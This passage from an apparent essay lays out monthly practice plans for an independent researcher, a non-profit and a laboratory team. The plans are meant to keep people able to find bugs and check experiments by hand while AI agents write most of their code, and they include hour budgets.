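**The independent researcher** started work in 2025 and has always had agents to write code. They practise for four hours on the first Friday of each month. They spend two sessions looking for planted bugs and the third reproducing one published figure, then repeat the cycle.

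The main difficulty for independent researchers is getting feedback. Two of them can solve this by each breaking a script for the other to fix, which also makes it harder to skip a session. Someone without a partner can have an agent plant the fault and save the answer in a file to open afterwards. The assistance rule would let the agent set the exercise but not help solve it. Agents may plant bugs that are too easy to find, so the replication is useful as a second challenge.

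The researcher skips any month with a grant deadline. After six months, they compare their recent first attempts with those from the first two months. If they find faults easily, they move to one session every two months. If they have made no progress, they should find a mentor or a course before spending more time practicing alone.

**The non-profit** has three senior researchers, five junior ones and four people who don't run experiments. It starts with a short questionnaire about what people still do without AI. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* is a useful template, but its first question is the person's name, and a small organization would get more candid answers without that question.

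The five juniors have a half-day session each month. Each junior spends 75 minutes alone looking for a fault, then 45 minutes writing down its cause and how fixing it would change the result. A senior colleague then explains the answer for an hour, and the juniors spend the last hour on a related script. The seniors take turns preparing the exercise, which takes four hours of preparation a month, and each senior also does a half-day audit every three months. All eight researchers have one manual day a year.

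| Activity | Hours a year |
|---|---|
| Junior sessions: 5 people × 4 hours × 12 | 240 |
| Senior audits: 3 people × 4 hours × 4 | 48 |
| Preparation: 4 hours × 12 | 48 |
| Manual day: 8 people × 8 hours | 64 |
| **Total** | **400** |

The senior who prepared the exercise can give the explanation within their four hours if they reuse old scripts, but writing new ones will take longer. Twelve people work about 23,040 hours a year, so the plan takes 1.7% of the organization's time. If money or time runs short, the organization should drop the seniors' audits first, because the juniors probably have more to gain.

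**The laboratory team** can't easily stop its agents for a day, and its work no longer resembles writing code by hand. Each person therefore does a two-hour checking drill every month. In the first hour, they check a copy of a recent experiment without AI and commit to a verdict. In the second, they use an AI reviewer. Half the team practises at a time while the other half answers the agents' questions.

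Every three months, each person also spends a half-day writing the scoring code or loss function for a real experiment, then compares it with the agent's version. This keeps some unassisted work in the code where silent errors matter most. Including the two hours a month someone spends preparing the drills, the plan takes 424 of the team's 19,200 annual hours.

The team lead takes part too, since leads approve results and may have gone longest without reading code. Scores stay out of performance reviews. A large laboratory also has enough teams to run a comparison, which the researcher and the non-profit can't do. Some teams could do the full plan while others spend the same hours only on checking drills with AI. If people in both groups then find the same number of faults in new experiments, and the comparison is large enough to detect a useful difference, the laboratory should drop the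 unassisted part.
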